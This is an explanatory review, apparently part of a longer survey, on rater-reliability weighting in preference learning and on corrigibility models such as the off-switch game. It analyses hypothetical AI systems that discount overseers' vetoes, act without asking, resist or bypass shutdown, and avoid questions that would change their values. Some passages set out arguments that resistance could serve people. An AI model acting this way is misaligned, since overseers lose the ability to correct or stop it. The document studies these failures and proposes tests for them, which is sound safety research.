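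| Raters | Large random starting reward | Starting reward of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

Training often failed when it started from a large random reward, even though three of the four raters were reliable. The first updates gave more trust to whichever raters happened to agree with the random reward, and those raters then reinforced it. Smaller random starts did little damage. In a separate set of runs, three mixtures in which reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones reached the right direction at least 92% of the time when the typical reward gap at the start was at most 0.5.

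The same rule held for every possible mix of ten reliable, random and adversarial raters. Starting from zero gave the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones and about half the time when the numbers were equal, but it failed when there were more adversarial raters. Random raters had little effect because their labels have no consistent direction.

For the control tasks, Hosseini and colleagues simulated three reliable raters and one who consistently tended to prefer the worse behavior. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time. The best competing method, which filters out suspicious comparisons, succeeded roughly half as often, and a method that weighted all raters equally almost never succeeded. A consistent adversary can even be more useful than a rater who chooses at random. In a walking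 task with two reliable raters and three random ones, replacing one random rater with an adversary raised the score after 500 comparisons from 263 to 533.

These tests support using the method to handle saboteurs and people who misread the instructions, as long as those raters are outnumbered. Every rater in the tests follows one shared true reward, opposes it or ignores it. The method would not distinguish saboteurs from a sincere minority whose preferences mostly oppose the majority's.

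Hosseini and colleagues also prove that, apart from the sign, comparisons can determine the reward and the trust values up to shifts and rescaling. The proof requires raters to share some comparisons. In the control tasks they shared none, and only the common reward network connected one rater's labels with another's, so the theorem does not guarantee the success observed in those experiments.

### Scoring single comparisons

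Some methods don't use rater identities and instead give each comparison its own weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses Crowd-BT's formula but attaches the reliability to the comparison instead of the rater. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. If the weights were unconstrained, the best fit would reverse every label that contradicts the learner's predictions, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for lowering a weight. Labels that match the learner's predictions, or contradict them only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1.

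The method measures how strongly the learner's scores contradict a label, relative to the spread of the learner's score differences. In the language model experiments, a label kept its full weight on the first pass unless the learner scored the other response higher by more than 0.85 standard deviations, estimated in a way that resists outliers. At two standard deviations, the first pass lowered the weight to 0.66. The method ignores the rater's record, so it lowers the weight of a contradicted label just as much for someone with a thousand careful labels as for a newcomer.

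A single label contains very little evidence about its own correctness. Luo and colleagues ask how well anyone could tell a faithful label from a reversed one if the true scores were known and the two cases were equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

where d is the true score difference. For a difference of 1 this is 27%, because people often choose the lower-scored response in close comparisons without any mistake in recording. For a difference of 4 it is 1.8%. Identifying every reversed label among 10,000 takes score differences of about ln 10,000, or 9.2, at which people would choose the better response 99.99% of the time. Few preference data sets consist of such easy pairs, and a real learner doesn't know the true scores.

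Luo and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on about 20,000 comparisons after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. They compared RW-DPO with PLC-DPO, another method that uses the learner's predictions to correct individual labels. The win rates below are against models trained with plain DPO on data with no reversed labels. The last two columns show how much of each method's total correction fell on the reversed labels.

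| Labels reversed | DPO win rate | PLC-DPO win rate | RW-DPO win rate | PLC-DPO correction on reversed labels | RW-DPO correction on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

Both methods kept their win rates as the labels got worse. But PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels exactly as often as random corrections would have. RW-DPO was more selective and did no better on average. Both methods beat plain DPO on win rate but predicted the original preferences slightly less accurately. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method has identified which labels are wrong, and the same caution applies to RE-PO's results.

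RW-DPO lowered the weight of only 30% to 31% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. With 10% of labels reversed, about three quarters of the labels it down-weighted had not been reversed. A developer could use the down-weighted labels to choose comparisons to recheck, but deleting them all would mostly remove labels that there was no known reason to doubt.

RW-DPO also depends on its first fit, which is ordinary DPO on all the labels. Its main guarantees require this fit to point in nearly the right direction. Luo and colleagues expect but don't prove that this holds when errors are random and the data are suitably symmetric. They also show how a minority of errors can make this condition fail if the errors depend on what is being compared. Suppose raters choose the longer response whenever length and quality conflict, which happens in 20% of pairs. Most labels are right,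 but "longer is better" fits every label, so the first fit rewards length. Any rater who preferred a shorter, better response would then look wrong.

In simulations where errors depended on an irrelevant feature, the later steps could do little to correct them. With 10% to 40% of labels reversed, plain DPO learned a direction that was off by an average of 34 degrees. RW-DPO reduced this average to 32 degrees, compared with 9 degrees when training on the correct labels.

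## Testing whether a learner drifts toward its own judgment

When a training method estimates raters' reliability by comparing their labels with the learner's predictions, a rater can lose influence just because the learner has become more confident. The learner drifts toward its own judgment when labels count for less because they contradict its predictions.

### The feedback loop in numbers

Suppose that a rater labels 100 comparisons and agrees with the learner on 70 of them. RE-PO estimates the rater's reliability from this agreement and from the learner's confidence. On a comparison where the two agree, either both are right or both are wrong. If the learner has the same confidence p in its preferred answer every time and the rater has reliability r, the expected agreement rate a is

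a = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

Solving for r gives the best-fitting reliability:

r = (a − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If the learner has 80% confidence in its own judgment, the estimate of the rater's reliability, r, is (0.70 − 0.20)/0.60, or 83%. Bayes' rule then gives each of the 30 disputed labels a 56% chance of being correct. At 90% confidence, these figures fall to 75% and 25%, although the learner has no new evidence about the rater.

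| Learner's confidence | Rater's estimated reliability | Chance that a disputed label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 83% | 56% |
| 90% | 75% | 25% |
| 95% | 72% | 12% |
| 100% | 70% | 0% |

At 70% confidence, the learner expects to be wrong on 30 comparisons. That is enough to explain every disagreement, so the rater appears perfectly reliable. At full confidence, the rater's estimated reliability is the rate at which the rater agrees with the learner.

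The loop also removes the pressure that would otherwise make the learner less confident. Ordinary training on these labels would pull a learner that is 80% confident toward 70%, its actual rate of agreement with the rater. RE-PO instead sets a target of 95% for the learner's answer on the 70 agreed comparisons and 44% on the 30 disputed ones. These targets average 80%, so the disagreement lowers the rater's estimated reliability but leaves the learner's average confidence unchanged. A learner that starts at 90% likewise stays at 90%.

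This calculation assumes that the learner can't tell from a comparison's content whether the rater will dispute it. If the learner can tell, each disputed label still pulls it slightly toward the rater, as long as the estimated reliability is above one half. After enough passes through the data, the learner may adopt the rater's view or just memorize the labels. But this pull weakens as the learner becomes more confident, so training may well end before the learner has changed much.

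### When the loop helps and when it hides mistakes

Discounting disputed labels is useful if the learner is usually right about them. Suppose the learner is 90% confident, and both it and the rater are right on the 70 comparisons where they agree. The table shows two ways the other 30 could turn out.

| | Learner right on 27 of 30 disputes | Learner right on 3 of 30 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's accuracy | 97% | 73% |
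| Rater's accuracy | 73% | 97% |
| Rater's estimated reliability | 75% | 75% |
| Chance given to each disputed label | 25% | 25% |
| Correct labels that lose weight | 3 | 27 |

RE-PO calculates the same reliability and weights in both cases. This protects the learner from 27 bad labels in the first case, but in the second it discounts 27 corrections. With one label per comparison, those corrections were the only evidence that the learner was wrong.

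### Conditions that prevent drift

The formula gives the right reliability if the learner is right as often as its confidence implies and its errors are independent of the rater's. It can be wrong even if the learner is well calibrated on average. Suppose a learner is 90% confident about everything. It is right on 45% of medical comparisons, which make up a tenth of the data, and on 95% of the rest, so it is right 90% of the time overall. A nurse labels only the medical comparisons and is right 90% of the time. She agrees with the learner on 46% of them, so the formula gives her a reliability of 45%. Because this is below one half, RE-PO treats her labels as evidence for the responses she rejected.

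Errors that a rater shares with the learner make the rater look more reliable. For example, someone who pastes every comparison into the same model and copies its answer will always agree with the learner and look perfectly reliable.

Evidence from other people can counteract an overconfident learner. Suppose a learner is 90% confident in an answer that the nurse rejects, which is odds of 9 to 1 against her answer. If two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree with her, their labels give odds of 16 to 1 in favor of it. Together, these odds give her answer a 64% chance of being correct, even before counting her own label. Known answers to some of the items help in the same way if they cover the topics where the learner is weak.

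The training method must also not raise the learner's confidence without evidence. Some methods do this deliberately, and experiments with them show what happens when a model relies more on itself than on its supervisor.

### Trusting a strong model over a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model could learn from a weaker one without copying its mistakes. They trained small models from the GPT-4 family on correct answers, used them to label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

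gap recovered = (result with weak labels − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

If the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 70% after training on the weak model's labels and 80% after training on correct labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap.

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the training loss. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives the formula:

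loss = (1 − γ) × (loss against the weak label) + γ × (loss against the model's own predicted answer)

The weight γ starts at zero and rises during training. In the example with 70 agreements and 30 disputes, γ = 0.5 sets the target for the learner's own answer at 100% when the label matches it and 50% when it doesn't, for an average of 85%. Ordinary training would pull a learner at 80% confidence down toward 70%, but this loss pulls it up toward 85%, regardless of whether the learner or the labels are right.

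On 22 language tasks, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. The student also agreed with its supervisor less, mainly because it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues could establish this only because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, they would have seen only a fall in agreement, which drift would also produce.

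The confidence term made results slightly worse for smaller students and did not help on every task. On data for training ChatGPT's reward models, the setting closest to value learning, plain training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Training the student first on the text of the responses, without the preferences, worked best there and added 10 to 20 percentage points.

Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may be too favorable. The strong models had probably seen material similar to many of the tasks during pretraining, and future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than these models imitated those of weaker models. The student's judgment was usually better than its supervisor's on these tasks. That is a good reason to let it overrule the supervisor on such tasks, but it doesn't justify doing so when the two disagree about values.

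Later results with open models are more modest. Using Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, the research group EleutherAI found that students consistently outperformed their supervisors on 21 language data sets. Most changes to the training method didn't help, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reported a slight improvement from the term on harmlessness data with GPT-2 models. In a baseline for Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a small Qwen teacher and a larger Qwen student.

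Changes in the data make the task harder. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that the strong model's abilities were usually used less fully when the supervisor labeled data unlike its own training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. That can remove a supervisor's mistakes, but it would also remove the nurse's corrections if the student were confidently wrong about medicine. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak teacher's internal representations to decide which of its labels to trust, but a developer can't inspect a human rater in this way.

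### Training without any raters' labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, go further and let a pretrained model produce all the labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. It scores a set of labels by

U = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

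where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search typically begins with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, fixes any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if U rises. For preferences, a contradiction would be labeling A better than B and also B better than A.

ICM did as well as training on correct labels at judging math solutions and recognizing common misconceptions. On Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot responses, it did better than training on one crowdsourced label per pair. The test answers came from a majority vote of four people, so this is evidence that a model's own judgment can match a group's judgment better than labels from individuals do. With ICM, the model was 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with an estimated 60% for people.

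ICM did no better than chance on an unusual preference. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM failed because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with mentioning the sun. Labels from someone with that preference would have revealed it immediately. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to one persona at a time, so the model at least has a description of whose views to predict.

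*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods can work. It treats coherence as a way to prevent overfitting, with the pretrained model as the prior, and argues that this model is the best prior available in practice because it has learned from so much data. But a prior based on what people in general write is a poor guide to what a particular rater values.

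ICM lost only a moderate amount of accuracy on the misconceptions task when all the initial labels were wrong, because the search could revise them. But in preliminary tests, starting with the model's own guesses for every example often trapped the search in a poor solution.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correct ones. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labeled examples. Showing these models the task apparently mattered more than teaching them what a good answer was. The results for misconceptions may also be too high, because the consistency check there used the correct labels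 to decide which answers had to match.

The advantage disappeared with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods they tested improved less, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. When they tried to reproduce ICM on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels, which the method is not supposed to need.

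In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods related to ICM, though not ICM itself, on harder data. One of these methods takes less compute than ICM and uses the model's predictions as examples for its next round of predictions. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two math solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

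Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political value statements. A good method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the values, but every method was about equally confident in both. In a system that judges raters by the learner's predictions, such confidence would make people seem unreliable merely for having different politics. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures may go unnoticed, because people would use such methods where they have no answer key.

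### Why self-training amplifies the first answer

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model's first preference can become fixed. In one common method, the model answers a question several times and earns a reward whenever an answer matches its most common one. Suppose this answer starts with a probability of 60% and each round multiplies its odds by 2.7. Its probability rises to 80%, 92% and then 97%, whether or not it is correct.

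Relying on its own judgment can help a model that is usually right. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports better reasoning after training that rewards only confidence. On about 17,000 math problems, the method of He and colleagues at first matched training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, this collapse came after about 1,000 training steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided it.

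He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22, the model kept its initial answer, right or wrong, and became more confident in it. It switched from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. Training on problems the model got wrong could still correct its answers to other problems, so a rising score on new questions doesn't show that the model has fixed its original mistakes.

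They consider external checks, such as compilers and proof checkers, a more promising source of rewards because these stay reliable as the model improves. For questions of value, the closest thing to an external check is people's judgment, which a drifting learner discounts.

### Why model-judged win rates cannot reveal drift

A win rate judged by a language model measures how well the learner's responses match the judge's preferences. If the learner and the judge share a preference that people don't, drift toward it raises the win rate. Suppose people want a cautious answer on 20% of prompts, while the learner and the judge both favor a bold one. A learner that has drifted is compared with one that follows people's labels, and the two are equally good on the remaining prompts. The judge gives the drifted learner a win rate of 60%, but people would give it 40%.

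RE-PO's evaluation has this limitation. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge. The length-corrected win rate rose from 36.3% to 40.4% for Llama and from 30.2% to 32.9% for Mistral, gains similar to those under the original judge. This shows that the gains don't depend on one judge's quirks, but they could still depend on preferences that language models share, and models often share errors.

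The test of RE-PO's reliability estimates has the same problem, because it used GPT-4o's preferences as the truth. If GPT-4o is wrong about a kind of comparison and a person is right, that person's "true" reliability is low, so a low estimate counts as a success. The test therefore can't show whether RE-PO discounts people who disagree with language models for good reasons.

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons and trained a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding, where it is easier to establish who is right. On chat and safety, only people's judgments could show whether the higher scores reflect what people want or what the two reward models have in common.

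### How to test for drift

The first step is to record, for each label, the learner's answer and confidence before it trains on that label, the rater's identity, the weight the label received, and the learner's answer at the end of training. Researchers can then calculate how often the learner ends up with the rater's answer on items where the two initially disagreed, separately for each rater and topic. Comparing this with a second run that weights all labels equally shows how much of the result comes from the weighting.

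This takes little extra work, because a method like RE-PO already calculates most of these numbers. The main warning sign is that disputed labels from the same raters lose weight as the learner becomes more confident, as in the fall from 56% to 25%. Any rater or topic whose labels the learner almost always overrules is also worth checking. Neither sign proves drift, since the learner may be right.

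Researchers can test for this drift by giving a random sample of disputed items to adjudicators who don't know which answer came from the rater and which from the learner. If RE-PO estimates that disputed labels have an average 25% chance of being correct, the adjudicators should side with the rater about 25 times in 100. With 100 items, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. If they side with the rater 50 times, the method is discounting too many good labels. The sample should include labels of every weight, along with some items on which the rater and learner agreed, since they may share mistakes.

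Adjudicators' own values also affect their verdicts. If the learner refuses to answer the question about disciplining pets and everyone on the panel thinks like Ana, the panel will confirm that Ben was wrong. The developer should therefore include people who hold each of the main views and let them mark both answers as reasonable. A language model is a poor substitute for this panel because it may share the learner's preferences.

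The next step is to refit from a different starting model, using the same labels and settings. If a rater's estimated reliability changes from 83% to 75%, the difference comes from the models, since the rater's labels are the same. Cao and colleagues did this with Mistral and Llama on MultiPref and found similar distributions of estimates, with slightly less spread for Llama. They describe the low-scoring raters as people whose labels are "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences".

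Two sets of reliability estimates can have similar distributions even when individual raters' scores differ, so a developer should compare the estimates rater by rater. Ideally, the developer should choose a second model that disagrees with the first on the topics that matter, or train one to disagree. Two models with the same blind spot will give the nurse the same low score, so agreement between models is only weak evidence that an estimate is right.

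The strongest test is to estimate reliability without the learner's predictions. If several people labeled each item, as in MultiPref, the developer can fit Dawid-Skene to their labels and compare each rater's estimate with the one from training. If each item has only one label, the developer has to collect extra labels on a sample or use gold questions. If the raters who disagree most with the learner have much lower estimates only when its predictions are included, the predictions are probably the cause.

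Dawid-Skene can also give a low score to someone who holds a minority view, so the two estimates may agree and both be misleading. Giving a rater some of the same items again helps detect this. If the rater answers the repeats consistently but their estimated reliability after training is 50%, carelessness can't explain the low estimate, and someone should look at what the rater and the learner disagree about.

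## When inferring reliability undermines oversight

A low reliability estimate reduces a rater's influence over training, and the same kind of estimate can determine whether a system obeys someone who tells it to stop. An overseer who can veto a system's actions is much like a rater, because a veto labels an action as bad. But a single veto may have to stop a harmful action on its own, whereas training usually draws on thousands of labels.

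### When a system gains by deferring

Suppose that an action is worth +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise. The system can act at once, or it can propose the action to an overseer whose veto makes the outcome 0. The overseer judges correctly with probability r, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields +1 when the overseer allows a good action and −1 when the overseer allows a bad one:

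value of deferring = qr − (1 − q)(1 − r) = q + r − 1

value of acting = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

The difference is r − q, so the system gains by deferring only if r exceeds q. RE-PO makes the same comparison to decide when a label is probably wrong. If the system is 95% sure of each action, an overseer who is right 90% of the time lowers the total. In 1,000 such actions, this overseer would stop 45 of the 50 bad ones but also 95 of the 950 good ones.

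Most people would accept some needless vetoes to prevent a disaster. If a bad action costs L instead of 1, the system gains by deferring when

r/(1 − r) > q/((1 − q)L)

For a system that is 95% sure, the required accuracy falls quickly as the possible loss grows.

| Loss from a bad action | Overseer accuracy above which deferring beats acting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 66% |

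If the loss exceeds 19, acting without permission is worse than doing nothing. The system then has to choose between asking and doing nothing, and asking can be the worse choice if the overseer is often wrong. At a loss of 100, asking is worthwhile only if the overseer is right at least 84% of the time.

All these thresholds depend on the system's confidence being accurate. Suppose that a system is 95% sure of its actions but right only 70% of the time, and that a good action is worth 1, a bad action −1 and a blocked action 0. The system calculates that acting is worth 0.90 and that deferring to a 90% accurate overseer is worth 0.85, so it bypasses the overseer. The true values are 0.40 for acting and 0.60 for deferring, so it should have deferred.

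### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a more general version in which the action can have any value U to the human. A robot tries to maximize U without knowing what U is. The robot can act, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Disabling the off switch counts as acting.

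If the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting removes every bad outcome and keeps every good one. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human decides this way, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

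They then let the human make mistakes. The robot's estimate of U has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, so its average measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's value. P(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second is what the loss from overrides would be if they were unrelated to U.

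Suppose an action has an expected value of 1, and the human perceives its value with random error whose standard deviation is 1. Waiting gains 0.32 if the robot's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2, but loses 0.02 if that standard deviation is 1 and 0.13 if it is 0.5. The human is equally fallible in all three cases, so the robot can lose its reason to wait just by becoming more certain about what she wants.

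Weaker oversight is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *Human Control* (2023) gives sufficient conditions for a system of this kind to shut down when a careful human wants it to. One condition is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, which few real overseers could meet.

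### How an objection counts against the objector

These calculations take the overseer's accuracy as known. A real system has to estimate it, and each veto is part of the evidence.

Suppose a system assigns a 95% probability to its action being good, and considers it equally likely that the overseer is 95% or 60% accurate. An overseer with 95% accuracy would veto 9.5% of such actions, and one with 60% accuracy would veto 41%. A single veto therefore lowers the probability that the overseer is 95% accurate from 50% to 19%, and the system still assigns an 85% probability to the action being good. If the system had taken the overseer's accuracy as fixed at 95%, the veto would have lowered that probability to 50%.

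If the overseer had allowed the action instead, the chance that they were the accurate one would have risen to 61%, so overseers gain influence when they agree with the system and lose it when they object.

The effect accumulates. Suppose a bad action has a payoff of −10 and the overseer vetoes every proposal. The system considers each proposal separately, checking only whether the overseer's expected accuracy is above the 65.5% threshold.

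| Proposal | Overseer's expected accuracy | Does the system ask? | Confidence in the action after a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% | Yes | 84.7% |
| Second | 66.6% | Yes | 90.5% |
| Third | 61.8% | No | – |

The system obeys both vetoes because, with so much at stake, it would go ahead only if it were more than 90.9% sure. But it carries out the third action without asking. The first two actions never happened, so there were no outcomes to show whether the system or the overseer was right. If a fault in the system made all three actions bad, the overseer's two vetoes were correct, yet because of them the overseer lost the power to stop the third action.

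This depends on the system treating its own accuracy as known and doubting only the overseer's. Suppose instead that the system's accuracy, like the overseer's, is equally likely to be 95% or 60%. A veto then lowers each one's chance of being 95% accurate from 50% to 36%, and leaves the system 50% sure that the action is good. How much a disagreement lowers the system's trust in the overseer therefore depends on what the system assumes about its own accuracy.

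### What obedience costs

A system that obeyed every order would avoid this problem, but it would also carry out people's mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, work out what that costs. In their model, a human orders an action at each step and a robot either follows the order or does something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, which for a car might include speed and comfort. Only the human knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from the orders. The human is noisily rational:

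P(ordering action a) ∝ exp(value of a / β)

A small β means the human nearly always orders the best action, and a large β means the orders are close to random.

Milli and colleagues compare the robot's reward with what it would have earned by following every order. They prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the weights, never earns less in expectation than one that always obeys. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns the true weights, it comes to follow only the optimal orders. A less rational human leaves the robot more room to improve on obedience, but also gives noisier orders, so the robot takes longer to learn from them.

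This is a good argument against blind obedience. If a child accidentally turns on a car's manual driving mode, the car shouldn't hand over control. But the theorem assumes that the robot's model can represent what the human cares about, and Milli and colleagues think it almost certain that real models of human preferences will be wrong in some way.

They therefore simulated robots with wrong models, typically with ten actions to choose from and ten features that mattered. Robots that lacked some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and still did better than one that always obeyed. Missing features are more harmful because orders that depend on them look like errors. A robot with no feature for animal welfare would tend to see Ana's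 objections to hitting pets as mistakes.

A wrong estimate of the human's rationality, β, did no harm to a robot that used the weights making the orders most probable. The error multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number, so the robot chooses the same actions. A wrong β can change the actions of the theoretically optimal robot, because β also determines how far the orders can outweigh its prior assumptions. Even the first robot is unaffected only if it uses a single β for all orders. If it estimates a separate β for each of several overseers, it can still go wrong by trusting the wrong overseer.

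Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features. If its model is adequate, some set of weights will usually make any single ordered action the best one, so a robot that infers the most probable weights from that order alone should nearly always agree with it. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it could have explained each one separately. If it often can't, it keeps obeying from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

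The test is valuable because it treats an order the robot can't explain as evidence that the robot's model is wrong, whereas the veto calculation treated it as evidence that the human is unreliable. Milli and colleagues conclude that systems should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### When the system's model is wrong

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the arguments for deference fail when people most need an off switch. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of models, including the off-switch game, in which a system tries to maximize a human's reward while learning what that reward is.

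In Carey's example, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty system then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it scores that action as either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 the human can gain at best.

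A shutdown order doesn't help. Every hypothesis in the faulty system's model implies that it should continue, so it can only attribute the order to human error. More orders would not change this conclusion.

Carey then considers a system that programmers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys, for an expected payoff of 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the place where the command works if it can. Programmers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then a working system would shut itself down too. They could instead set the reward equal to what the system expects from continuing. In that case, even a trivial benefit from bypassing the switch, such as reusing the switch's parts, would make the system bypass it.

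The test for missing features has a similar weakness. Suppose a system's model treats a good action and a bad action as the same. The system sees the human give the same order every time, predicts it perfectly and passes the test, but then carries out the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the system will permanently ignore orders to shut down.

A bug can defeat almost any safety method, including a hard-coded switch, but some methods need more parts to be correct than others. Deference based on inference requires an adequate reward function, prior and model of the human. Carey wants a shutdown module that is small enough for people to verify and would work even if all three were wrong, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

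### After the system has learned all it can

Even without a bug, a system's uncertainty about human values may only temporarily keep it from resisting shutdown. This objection, called the problem of fully updated deference, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a system that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The system starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch.

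The programmer's reaction rules out the first theory. If the system guesses between the other two, it can expect half the achievable value. If people would achieve more than half on their own, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. But staying on, finding out which theory is right and then acting on it is better still, so the system has a reason to resist being switched off now. Once it has finished learning, it has no further use for people's objections. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, it will never find out, because it gave every other possibility zero probability.

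In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published with the explanation, Russell replied that the argument depends entirely on this last assumption. He said a sensible system would start with a broad range of theories and never be completely certain of a false one. Even if it were slightly wrong, people might get 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Russell also pointed out that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the system should ask permission for that too unless it is sure that observing is harmless.

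Yudkowsky answered that the system can stop deferring while still uncertain, as long as it expects that further evidence isn't worth collecting. It can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He thinks every learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values, and that the system would then prevent anyone from correcting the rule.

Russell's position has a stronger defense. Suppose the system's theories include the true one and its probabilities are well calibrated. If it concludes that shutting it down would be bad for people, it is probably right, so its resistance serves their interests. On this view, the main dangers are a bad choice of starting theories and commercial pressure to build systems that act effectively but judge their own uncertainty poorly. These dangers are serious, but they are not specific to deference.

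The best answer to this defense is that people want an off switch in case the learning procedure is wrong. If the switch is reliable only when the procedure would eventually find the right values, it offers no protection against that error. Uncertainty can still be a useful stopgap while systems have much left to learn, and it may give researchers enough time to improve their models of human error.

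The two sides disagree mainly about whether a system's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. This seems quite possible for reliability estimates. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't separate values from mistakes, so a system can run out of evidence and still treat a sincere objection as an error. Training might produce deference that need not come from the system's uncertainty about values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by Christiano in which rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown could make a system's acceptance of correction stable.

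### The incentive to influence the estimate

A system that learns its values from people may benefit from controlling what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a deliberately absurd example. A system assigns a 50% chance to the theory that baking cakes is good and 50% to the theory that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which theory is right.

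Suppose the system already knows the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes and bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, each death still counts as half a point, so three deaths score 1.5. The system avoids the question because its values would change only if it heard the answer.

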